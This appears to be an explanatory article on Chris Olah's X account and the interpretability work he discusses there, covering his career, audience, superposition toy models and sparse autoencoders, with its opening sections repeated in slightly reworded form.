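# Chris Olah's X account (@ch402) on mechanistic interpretability and AI safety

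## What the account is and who reads it

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He posts on X as @ch402, mainly about mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. People train neural networks instead of programming them step by step, so a company can build one that translates or recognises faces without anyone knowing how it does so. Olah gave the field its name, and on X he explains its results in threads (runs of linked short posts) and argues that it matters for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. A June 2023 thread discusses how hard it will be to make powerful AI safe. His best-known forecast, from October 2023, is about the prospects of mechanistic interpretability.

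### Olah's work and present role

Olah came to this research without a university degree. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview, the host Rob Wiblin says that Olah spent four years at Google Brain, a deep learning group at Google, working on tools to visualise what goes on inside neural networks, then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, and then started a new company, Anthropic, with several OpenAI colleagues. Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, a profile for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, adds that Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018 and that the team there was called Clarity. Alongside these jobs he co-founded Distill, an online journal whose articles had interactive diagrams. Olah announced it on his blog in March 2017, though Wiblin dates it to 2018. It published about thirty long articles before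 its exhausted editors suspended it in 2021.

Olah may no longer run Anthropic's interpretability team, despite what that profile suggests. Jay, writing on 28 November 2026, describes him as its leader. Five days later, the team published *Interpretability team priorities update* under Lindsey's name (Lindsey, 2026), explaining a turn towards present-day safety work. An earlier note on priorities, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), listed Olah first among five authors. By December 2025, researchers elsewhere were already referring to "Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic" in the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

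This evidence doesn't prove that Olah has stepped back, since being listed first on a paper doesn't establish someone's role, and "Lindsey's team" could be one group among several. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that he directs the work day to day. When Olah posted in 2023 and early 2024 about where the field should go, he was helping to set the team's agenda, but a similar post from late 2026 may reflect only his own view.

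### Neurons, features and circuits

Olah writes largely for people who already know the field's vocabulary, so newcomers need to learn a few terms first.

A neural network that identifies the object in a photograph consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer receives the colours of the pixels, and each later layer receives the previous layer's outputs. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and subtracts a threshold. It outputs the resulting number, or zero if that number is negative. This output is the neuron's activation, though researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of outputs from a layer.

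Suppose one layer has neurons that detect windows and wheels in different parts of a picture. A neuron in the next layer has a weight of +1 for windows in the upper half, +1 for wheels in the lower half and −1 for windows in the lower half, with a threshold of 1.2. For a photograph of a car, the upper-window detector might output 0.9 and the lower-wheel detector 0.8. The sum is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.5, so the neuron is active. For the front of a house, with windows above and below and no wheels, the sum is 0.9 − 0.9 − 1.2 = −1.2, so the neuron outputs zero. Training found these weights, so the neuron became a crude car detector without a programmer defining what a car is.

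Windows, wheels and cars are all *features* here, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. The window and wheel detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a *circuit*, a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a recognisable computation. The numbers above are invented, but Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described a real car detector built in much this way in *Zoom In* (2020), the first article in their Distill series on circuits.

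A claim about a circuit can be checked in ways that a general impression of a network can't. If the neuron responds to windows above wheels, the network should contain weights that match that description, and the neuron should stop responding when the photograph is turned upside down. In the toy version it does, because the windows are now in the lower half, where they count against a car, and the wheels are in the upper half, where they have no weight.

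Many neurons are harder to interpret than this one. In the same image network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This is a *polysemantic neuron*, one that responds to several things that seem unrelated (a *monosemantic* neuron responds to a single thing). An observer can't tell from an activation of 0.7 on such a neuron whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

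The network may still have the information, spread across more than one neuron. Suppose cars activate neurons A and B, while cats activate only A. Then activations of (1, 1) mean a car and (1, 0) mean a cat, but A alone can't distinguish them. This is why interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space rather than as a property of one neuron. Superposition, Olah's preferred explanation for polysemantic neurons, builds on that idea.

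*Zoom In* proposed three hypotheses that later work relies on. The first is that features are real units that people can study rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand. The third, which the article calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Without universality, years spent on one network would teach researchers little about the next. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that people can genuinely understand neural networks with enough effort, and called this "a big bet" that most others were not making.

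### What Olah posts

The posts fall roughly into explanations of papers, comments on other people's results, job notices and arguments about safety. Digg, a news aggregator that also tracks AI researchers on X, sorted 179 of his recent posts by topic. Mechanistic interpretability made up 37.2%, careers 19.2% and a category that Digg labels safety audits 12.9%. These shares are only a rough guide, because none of them matches a whole number of posts out of 179 (37.2% would be 66.6 posts). Digg presumably splits some posts between topics or weights them.

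Olah began writing such explanations long before Anthropic existed. As a young researcher he wrote illustrated blog posts on machine learning, including *Understanding LSTM Networks* (August 2015), about a type of network that was then standard for language. By Jay's count, it has more than 3,600 academic citations, though no journal ever published it. Explaining why this work succeeded, Olah told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he was quite possibly the best in the world at the two combined.

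He also thought explanation deserved a researcher's time because it reduces what he calls "research debt", the poor exposition, bad notation and half-digested ideas that every newcomer to a scientific field has to struggle through. It is the scientific counterpart of technical debt, software engineers' term for hasty code that makes all later work slower. He said in the interview that many scientists take pride in the long climb to the front of their field, though the climb is often long because nobody has put enough work into explaining things. A thread that restates a long technical paper in a dozen posts reduces that debt a little, but it leaves out most of the evidence, so a reader who wants to judge a result still has to open the paper.

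Judging by the emails Olah receives, part of his audience wants to join the field, and job notices on X reach those people, which helps explain the share of the account devoted to careers. He told 80,000 Hours that whether to go to university was perhaps the question people asked him most. His answer for almost everyone who emailed was yes, because the alternative takes an unusual ability to work hard without being made to. He called 99% of the unsolicited emails he received terrible, and advised people to approach a somewhat less famous researcher whose papers they had really read. He had spent a week on some of his own cold emails.

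Olah rarely posts about politics. He did so in January and February 2026, and said he was reluctant to.

Two other outlets are easy to confuse with @ch402. Anthropic's own account, @AnthropicAI, announces many of the same papers, but its wording is the company's and isn't evidence of what Olah thinks. The Transformer Circuits Thread is the website where the interpretability team publishes its papers and informal notes, not a thread on X. In the January 2024 notes, Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. A post on X generally deserves less weight, since it is shorter and fewer people have usually reviewed it. Olah also has a financial stake in how people see Anthropic. *Forbes* reported in 2025 that his share of the company had made him a billionaire.

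### Who reads it

In June 2026 the account had 149,800 followers, and Digg placed it 21st in its AI ranking. The followers include Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; and Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain. Olah also has a smaller following on Bluesky, a rival network.

These figures show that the posts can reach people with influence over AI research, but not that those people read the posts or changed their minds because of them. Some followers will have come for reasons unrelated to interpretability. On 25 May 2026, shortly before the June count, Olah spoke at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence, and newspapers around the world covered it.

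The same difficulty arose in November 2026, when a post about Olah's old blog spread widely on X. According to Jay, its point was that Olah had no degree and that one excellent blog had got him everything, including a fortune in Anthropic shares. Jeff Dean, an eminent machine learning researcher who had brought Olah to Google Brain, shared it with congratulations to "my former intern @ch402". Dean also recalled explaining to Google's internship office that the intern he wanted was not a student and held a fellowship that paid him to stay out of university. Because the post was about money and a missing degree, very little of the attention it drew may have reached Olah's research.

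Olah's standing among specialists rests on his early work on interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in a short history of the field that for decades most people thought neural networks were inscrutable, and that Olah was one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme to understand them. Amodei is a longtime colleague of Olah's and acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view.

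A thread that Olah posted on 5 January 2023 offers better evidence of engagement. It concerned the comments that the interpretability team invites from outside researchers and publishes with its papers. Olah pointed out that many of these were partial or full replications, in which the commenters had redone some or all of the experiments to check the results. Replicating a paper takes close reading and working time, so even a few readers who do it are stronger evidence of the research's influence than a hundred thousand followers.

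This evidence is limited because the team chose whom to invite, and people who accept are likely to be interested already and perhaps well disposed to the work. A researcher who tried to repeat an experiment, failed and moved on might never appear among the comments. The commenters were also readers of the papers, not necessarily of the account. Some may have found the papers through Olah's posts, but others would have known the work anyway, and I know of no count of each group.

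### How the posts survive

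## What the account is and who reads it

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @ch402, mainly about mechanistic interpretability, his name for research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. People train neural networks instead of programming them step by step, so a company can build one that translates or recognises faces without anybody knowing how it does so. Olah explains the field's results in threads (runs of linked short posts) and argues that it matters for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. A thread from June 2023 discusses how hard it will be to make powerful AI safe. His best-known forecast, from October 2023, is about the prospects of mechanistic interpretability.

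### Olah's work and present role

Olah came to this research without a university degree. Rob Wiblin outlines Olah's career in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours. Olah spent four years at Google Brain, a deep learning group at Google, working on tools to visualise what happens inside neural networks. He then led the interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020, and then started Anthropic with several OpenAI colleagues. Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, a profile for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, adds that Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018 and that his team there was called Clarity. Alongside these jobs he co-founded Distill, an online journal that used interactive diagrams instead of the static figures of ordinary papers. He announced it on his blog in March 2017, though Wiblin dates it to 2018. Distill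 published about thirty long articles before its exhausted editors suspended it in 2021.

Olah may no longer run Anthropic's interpretability team, although Jay's profile of 28 November 2026 describes him as its leader. Five days after that profile, the team published *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) under Jack Lindsey's name, explaining a turn towards present-day safety work. An earlier note on priorities, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), had five authors, with Olah listed first. By December 2025, researchers outside Anthropic were already referring to "Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic" in the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

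None of this proves that Olah has stepped back, since a paper's first-listed author doesn't necessarily lead the team, and "Lindsey's team" could be one group among several. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that he directs the work day to day. In 2023 and early 2024, his posts about where the field should go came from someone helping to set the team's agenda, but a post from late 2026 may reflect only his own view.

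### Neurons, features and circuits

Olah writes largely for people who already know the field's vocabulary, so newcomers first need a few terms, which one example can explain.

A network that names the object in a photograph consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer receives the colours of the pixels, and each later layer receives the numbers output by the layer before it. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and subtracts a threshold. It outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. That output is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of outputs from a layer.

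Suppose that one layer has neurons that detect windows and wheels in different parts of the picture. A neuron in the next layer has a weight of +1 for windows in the upper half, +1 for wheels in the lower half and −1 for windows in the lower half, with a threshold of 1.2. For a photograph of a car, the upper-window detector might output 0.9 and the lower-wheel detector 0.8. The sum is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.5, so the neuron is active. For the front of a house, with windows above and below and no wheels, the sum is 0.9 − 0.9 − 1.2 = −1.2, so the neuron outputs zero. These weights, which were learned in training without a programmer defining a car, make the neuron a crude car detector.

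Windows, wheels and cars are all *features* in this example, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. The window and wheel detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them form a *circuit*, a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a recognisable computation. The numbers above are illustrative, but *Zoom In* (2020) describes a similar car detector in a real network. Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published the article in Distill as the first in a series on circuits.

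A claim about a circuit can be checked in ways that a general impression of a network can't. If the neuron detects windows above wheels, the network should contain weights that match this pattern, and the neuron should stop responding when the photograph is turned upside down. In the toy version it does stop, because the windows are now in the lower half, where they count against a car, and the wheels are in the upper half, where they have no weight.

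Many neurons are harder to interpret than this one. In the same image network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This is a *polysemantic* neuron, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things (a *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one). An observer who sees an activation of 0.7 on this neuron cannot tell from that alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

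The network may still have the information, spread over more than one neuron. Suppose cars activate neurons A and B, while cats activate only A. Then activations of (1, 1) mean a car and (1, 0) a cat, though A alone doesn't distinguish them. For this reason, interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space rather than a property of one neuron. Superposition, Olah's preferred explanation for polysemantic neurons, builds on that idea.

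*Zoom In* contains three hypotheses that the later work relies on: features are real units that people can study rigorously, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called the third hypothesis universality. Without universality, years spent studying one network would teach researchers little about the next.

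Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he thought of researchers as investors. They can work on what everyone agrees is important and bring it about slightly sooner, or they can look for something the rest of the field undervalues. He described his own work as "a big bet" that people can genuinely understand neural networks if they put enough effort into it, and said most others were not making that bet.

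### What Olah posts

The posts fall roughly into explanations of papers, comments on other people's results, job notices and arguments about safety. Digg, a news aggregator that also tracks AI researchers on X, sorted 179 of his recent posts by topic. Mechanistic interpretability made up 37.2%, careers 19.2% and what Digg calls safety audits 12.9%. These shares are best read as approximate, since none matches a whole number of posts (37.2% of 179 is 66.6). Digg presumably splits some posts between topics or weights them.

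Olah was writing explanations like these long before Anthropic existed. As a young researcher he wrote illustrated blog posts on machine learning, including *Understanding LSTM Networks* (August 2015), about a type of network that was then standard for language. By Jay's count, that post has more than 3,600 academic citations, though no journal published it. Explaining the posts' success, Olah told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he was quite possibly the best in the world at the two combined.

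Olah also argued that explanation deserves a researcher's time because science accumulates "research debt": poor exposition, bad notation and half-digested ideas that every newcomer has to struggle through. The term is an analogy to technical debt in software, where hasty code makes all later work slower. He said in the interview that many scientists take pride in how long it takes to reach the front of their field, when it often takes that long because nobody has put enough work into explaining things. A thread that restates a long technical paper in a few posts reduces that debt slightly, but it leaves out most of the evidence, so a reader who wants to judge a result still has to open the paper.

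The people who write to Olah help explain the share for careers, which seems odd for a research account. He told 80,000 Hours that the question people asked him most was perhaps whether to go to university. He told almost everyone who emailed to go, because the alternative takes an unusual ability to work hard without being made to. He called 99% of the unsolicited emails he received terrible, and advised people to approach a somewhat less famous researcher whose papers they had really read. He had spent a week on some of the unsolicited emails he wrote himself. So part of his audience wants to join the field, and a job notice on X has a fair chance of reaching them.

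Olah rarely posts about politics on the account. He wrote political posts in January and February 2026, and said he was reluctant to do so.

Two other outlets are easy to confuse with @ch402. Anthropic's account, @AnthropicAI, announces many of the same papers, but its posts are company statements, not evidence of Olah's own view. The Transformer Circuits Thread is a website, not a thread on X, where the interpretability team publishes its papers and informal notes. In the January 2024 notes, Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. A post on X probably deserves less weight than those notes because it is shorter and the work of one person. Olah also has a financial stake in how people see Anthropic. *Forbes* reported in 2025 that his share of the company had made him a billionaire.

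### Who reads it

In June 2026 the account had 149,800 followers, and Digg placed it 21st in its AI ranking. Its followers include Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; and Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain. Olah also has a Bluesky account with fewer followers.

These figures show that the posts can reach people with influence over AI research, but not whether those people read them or change their minds as a result. Following an account takes little effort, and some followers will have come for reasons unrelated to interpretability. On 25 May 2026, shortly before the June count, Olah spoke at the Vatican at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence, and the general press covered the event widely.

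In November 2026, a post about Olah's old blog spread across X. According to Jay, the post argued that Olah had no degree and that one excellent blog had got him everything, including a fortune in Anthropic shares. Jeff Dean, who had brought Olah to Google Brain, shared it and congratulated his former intern by the handle @ch402. Dean also recalled explaining to Google's internship office that the intern he wanted was not a student and held a fellowship that paid him to stay out of university. Dean is among the most eminent readers a machine learning researcher can have. But people were sharing a story about money and the lack of a degree, and they may have paid very little attention to the research.

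Olah's standing among specialists rests on his early work in interpretability. In a short history of the field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that for decades most people thought neural networks were inscrutable, and that Olah was one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme to understand how they work. Amodei has worked with Olah for years and admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view.

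A thread that Olah posted on 5 January 2023 is better evidence of engagement than a follower count. It discussed the comments that the interpretability team invites from outside researchers and publishes with its papers. Olah pointed out that many of these comments were partial or full replications, meaning that the commenters had redone some or all of the experiments to see whether they got the same results. To do that, they had to read the paper closely and spend their own working time checking it.

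The comments are limited evidence. The team chose whom to invite, and people who accept an invitation are likely to be interested already and perhaps sympathetic. A researcher who tried to repeat an experiment, failed and moved on might never appear among the comments. The commenters were also readers of the papers. Some may have found the papers through Olah's posts, but the comments don't show which of them would have known the work anyway.

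### How the posts survive

Most of what later readers know of @ch402 comes from saved copies, because X shows little of an account to visitors who aren't logged in. A copy may cut a thread short or leave out its images, which matters because Olah explains things in diagrams. Copies also tend to leave out replies, including any corrections or concessions Olah made further down the thread. Digg's sample of 179 recent posts is unlikely to reach back to the threads of 2022 and 2023. Olah may therefore have answered a critic or commented on a disappointing result even if no saved copy shows it.

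## Threads on features, circuits and superposition, 2022 to 2023

Several of Olah's threads from 2022 and 2023 are about the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a post from October 2023, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers can record every neuron in a neural network at once, silence any of them and test the response to any input, which in some ways makes a network easier to study than a brain. But if they go through a network of such neurons one at a time, noting what each responds to, they end up with a list of mixtures. Circuits are also harder to read, because a weight between two such neurons could matter for citations, for Korean or for both.

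### Superposition in a toy model

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to such mixtures because a network stores more features than it has neurons, by letting them overlap. This is hard to test on a real language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to count. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper Olah co-wrote, got round this by inventing the features. Their data are lists of numbers, one number per feature. Each feature is usually absent, with a value of zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A very small network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

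x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values and x′ is the reconstruction. Multiplying x by the matrix W gives a shorter list, the hidden activations, and multiplying that by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) returns it to the original length. The bias b is a constant added to each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden activations. Two features affect each other's outputs unless their directions are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference.

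Training adjusts W and b to make this loss as small as possible:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. A network with two hidden dimensions can have only two perpendicular directions, so it must either drop the other features or represent them with some interference. Without the ReLU, interference always adds more to the loss than representing more features removes, so the network keeps only the two most important features. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity, meaning how often a feature is absent.

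Elhage and colleagues tried this with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored two of them and ignored three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

### The pentagon, worked through

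The features, labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, each have a direction of length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144° apart. The leak between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, so if only A is active, with a value of 1, it adds 0.31 to each neighbour (B and E) and −0.81 to C and D. ReLU alone removes the negative leaks, and a bias of −0.31 brings the positive ones down to zero.

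The table gives each output before and after the bias and ReLU.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 → 0.69 | 0.31 → 0 | −0.81 → 0 | −0.81 → 0 | 0.31 → 0 |
| A and B | 1.31 → 1.00 | 1.31 → 1.00 | −0.50 → 0 | −1.62 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 → 0 | 0.62 → 0.31 | 0.19 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |

When only A is active, the network outputs the right feature but too weakly, at 0.69 instead of 1. Trained networks partly compensate by using direction vectors slightly longer than 1. When two neighbours are active together, both come out at exactly the right strength in this example.

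The last row is a real failure, because the network outputs B when A and C are active and B is absent. Changing the bias wouldn't help, because the directions for A and C add up to exactly 0.62 times the direction for B. The hidden activations are therefore identical for "A and C" and for "a moderate amount of B", so later layers can't distinguish the two and can only produce the output for whichever is more common.

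This is why superposition needs sparse features. If each of the five features is present in 5% of inputs, a level that Elhage and colleagues used in one of their pentagon experiments, two or more occur together in only about 2% of inputs. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs, which is too often for the pentagon to work well. Many features of language seem to be sparse. For instance, very few words in a large body of text refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature that tracks those references can usually share space with an unrelated one.

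A two-dimensional example also makes interference between features look worse than it has to be. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle represent far more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues had shown that superposition occurs in small networks trained on synthetic data, but they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

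### Toy models as counterexamples

In January 2023 Olah posted a thread that described toy models as "counterexamples". This use is more modest than treating them as miniature versions of real networks, and I think it is easier to defend. One small network is enough to refute a claim about all networks, though it can't establish how a large language model works. The pentagon, for example, refutes the claim that a layer can't represent more features than it has dimensions.

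Anthropic's interpretability team later gave up on a plan to train networks without superposition. The reasoning behind the plan was that if superposition makes neurons polysemantic, each neuron in a network without it should respond to only one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained why this fails, using a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.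 The team's experiments with larger networks supported the same conclusion.

Olah (2025) built another toy model like this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to illustrate how a simplified replacement for part of a network could produce the same outputs by a different method.

Another January 2023 thread was about memorisation. Language models can recite long passages of the Bible, but it wasn't clear how they store them. Using a separate neuron for each memorised passage would be very wasteful. Memorised passages are about as sparse as features can be, because two hardly ever occur at the same point in a text, so superposition should suit them well.

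Henighan, Carter and colleagues tested the idea in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) by training the same kind of toy network on a limited number of examples. Each example had 10,000 possible features, of which about ten were active, and the network had two hidden dimensions. With a small training set, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but the hidden activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored each example as if it were a feature. With a very large training set, it stored five of the true features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995.

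For training sets of intermediate size, neither pattern was clear, and performance on new data got worse before it got better, which is known as double descent. An outside researcher repeated the experiment for the paper's comments section and also found these three regimes, though in his networks the pentagon appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000.

The polygons were encouraging because memorisation might have been hopelessly messy. It looked messy when the researchers plotted features, the usual approach, but simple when they plotted examples instead. However, they had chosen very sparse data vectors of equal length to make the effect as clear as possible, and they called their account of memorisation naive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, one co-author guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that superposition was the hardest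 problem in mechanistic interpretability, which helps explain the excitement nine months later.

### Parallels with neuroscience

In threads from March and May 2023, Olah compared features in artificial networks with findings about brains. His main example was the high-low frequency detector. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the Distill series on circuits, describes fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image network, that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. One would respond to a hummingbird's sharply focused head feathers against a blurred background. Later layers use these neurons mostly to find the boundaries of objects.

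Olah and his co-authors hadn't expected such neurons to exist. Once they knew what to look for, they found them in three other image networks, about a third of the way through each. This was some evidence for the universality hypothesis from *Zoom In*. Finding the same kind of cell in a brain would be much stronger evidence, because brains and image networks have almost nothing in common except the need to make sense of images. In March 2023 Olah welcomed a neuroscience result that seemed to fit the hypothesis, and linked to the 2021 article.

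He also warned that he knew only part of the neuroscience literature. This matters because a researcher who knows one field well and samples another will remember the features that match and won't know how many don't.

Later evidence makes this parallel look stronger. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in mice that were looking at photographs and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to design images that should strongly excite each neuron, then showed those images to the mice. On average, the images produced about 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%. Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two, preferring a fine texture on one side and a coarser pattern on the other. As in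 the artificial networks, the division tended to fall along the edges of objects.

The match isn't exact, because the coarse side in the mouse cells responds to one fixed pattern, whereas the network's detectors draw on neurons that respond to coarse patterns in general. One good match is also little evidence of how many other features brains and artificial networks share.

### The thread of 5 October 2023

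By the spring of 2023 the team was trying to undo superposition in networks it had already trained. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* included a note, co-written by Olah, on using dictionary learning to do this. These methods look for a large set of directions (the dictionary) such that adding a few of them together reproduces any given activation. On 5 October, a day after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, Olah posted a thread about its result.

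The method in that paper is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. Its encoder takes the activations x of a layer and computes a strength fᵢ for each of a large number of learned features, using a weighted sum and a ReLU, much as an ordinary layer does. Its decoder has a direction dᵢ of length 1 for each feature, and rebuilds the activations by adding these up in proportion to their strengths:

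x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero; without it, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features at once.

The pentagon shows why this might recover the right directions. Suppose the first network has put feature B at 72° from the horizontal. An autoencoder that learned the horizontal and vertical directions could rebuild B perfectly with strengths of 0.31 and 0.95, for a penalized total of 1.26. One that learned B's own direction would need only a single strength of 1. Since the features usually occur one at a time, the five corners of the pentagon give a lower total on average than the two axes, so training favors them. The autoencoder never sees a label such as "Korean text", so people or another AI model have to work out afterwards what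 each learned feature means.

Bricken and colleagues used this to try to explain the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion data points, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched the feature; the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This test is important because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on their effect on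 the model's predictions. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a nearly identical feature.

Bricken and colleagues admitted to choosing examples like this because they were easy to analyse. To check more typical features, one author scored a sample of features and neurons on how well he could explain them, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable and 0 meant he couldn't even form a hypothesis. Using a single rater from the team isn't ideal, but the blinding helps, as does a second test that didn't rely on him. In that test, an AI model was given explanations of what features and neurons respond to and predicted which tokens they would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

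Olah's thread also highlighted groups of features that behave like small state machines, which move between a few states by fixed rules. When the model writes a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature is active on the capitalised words and makes an underscore more likely. The underscore activates a second feature, which makes another capitalised word more likely, and so on. Four features together produce simple HTML, the code behind web pages, by alternating between tags and the spaces that separate them. Another group produces transcripts in the style of IRC, an old chat system, where each nickname is followed by a message.

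These groups aren't circuits in the usual sense, because no weights connect their features and the model didn't learn them as a unit. One feature influences the next only through the text the model writes. The examples also came from the smallest dictionary, with 512 features for 512 neurons, so they aren't evidence that the model stores more features than neurons. In larger dictionaries, each feature splits into several narrower ones, and the diagrams become more complicated.

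In the thread, Olah acknowledged simultaneous work by Hoagy Cunningham and others, who had independently reached similar conclusions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), a first version of which was public by September 2023, used the same method on a six-layer model. This is valuable support because neurons in a one-layer model, unusually, affect the output almost directly, which makes tidy features more likely.

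### "Primarily an engineering problem"

In the thread's most quoted claim, Olah wrote that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem". He meant that the main scientific risk had passed and that what remained was to make the method work on much larger models. Some researchers later doubted parts of this view, but there was a reasonable case for it in October 2023. A year earlier, nobody knew whether anyone could extract features from superposition in a real language model, and two groups had since done it.

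The engineering alone looked formidable. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder for one layer of 10,000 neurons, with a dictionary a hundred times larger, would have about 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Learning rare features might also require training it on a large part of the original training data. They thought it plausible that the autoencoder could cost more to train than the model it was meant to explain. They took some comfort in AI companies being good at problems of scale.

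But the experiment left open questions that more computing power wouldn't necessarily settle, including how much of the model the features explain. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit the layer brings to its predictions. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. The 79% figure measures how well the reconstruction works rather than how much researchers understand, because the reconstruction includes features that nobody can interpret. The missing part could also be the hardest to capture, since Bricken and colleagues expected a long tail of rare features, with each further gain needing more of them than the last.

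Feature splitting raised a more basic doubt about whether there is a correct number of features to find. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, including one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text, and larger dictionaries might keep dividing features like this. Bricken and colleagues suggested that having no correct number might not matter much, because a small dictionary could still summarize a larger one. Whether that conjecture holds depends on how networks represent information.

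They also had no good way to tell whether one dictionary was better than another. They relied on several imperfect signs, including whether the features made sense on inspection, and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". I find this the strongest reason to doubt Olah's phrase. Engineers can usually measure whether a change brings them closer to their goal. The goal here was a set of features that people understand and the model really uses, and nobody could measure that reliably.

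Even if superposition were completely solved, someone would still have to explain how a large model's features, which might number in the millions, combine to produce its behaviour. Bricken and colleagues called this a fundamental barrier in its own right. They thought AI might do much of the explaining, but added that leaving the understanding of AI to AI "may not be fully satisfying".

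## Olah's arguments about AI safety and the place of interpretability in it

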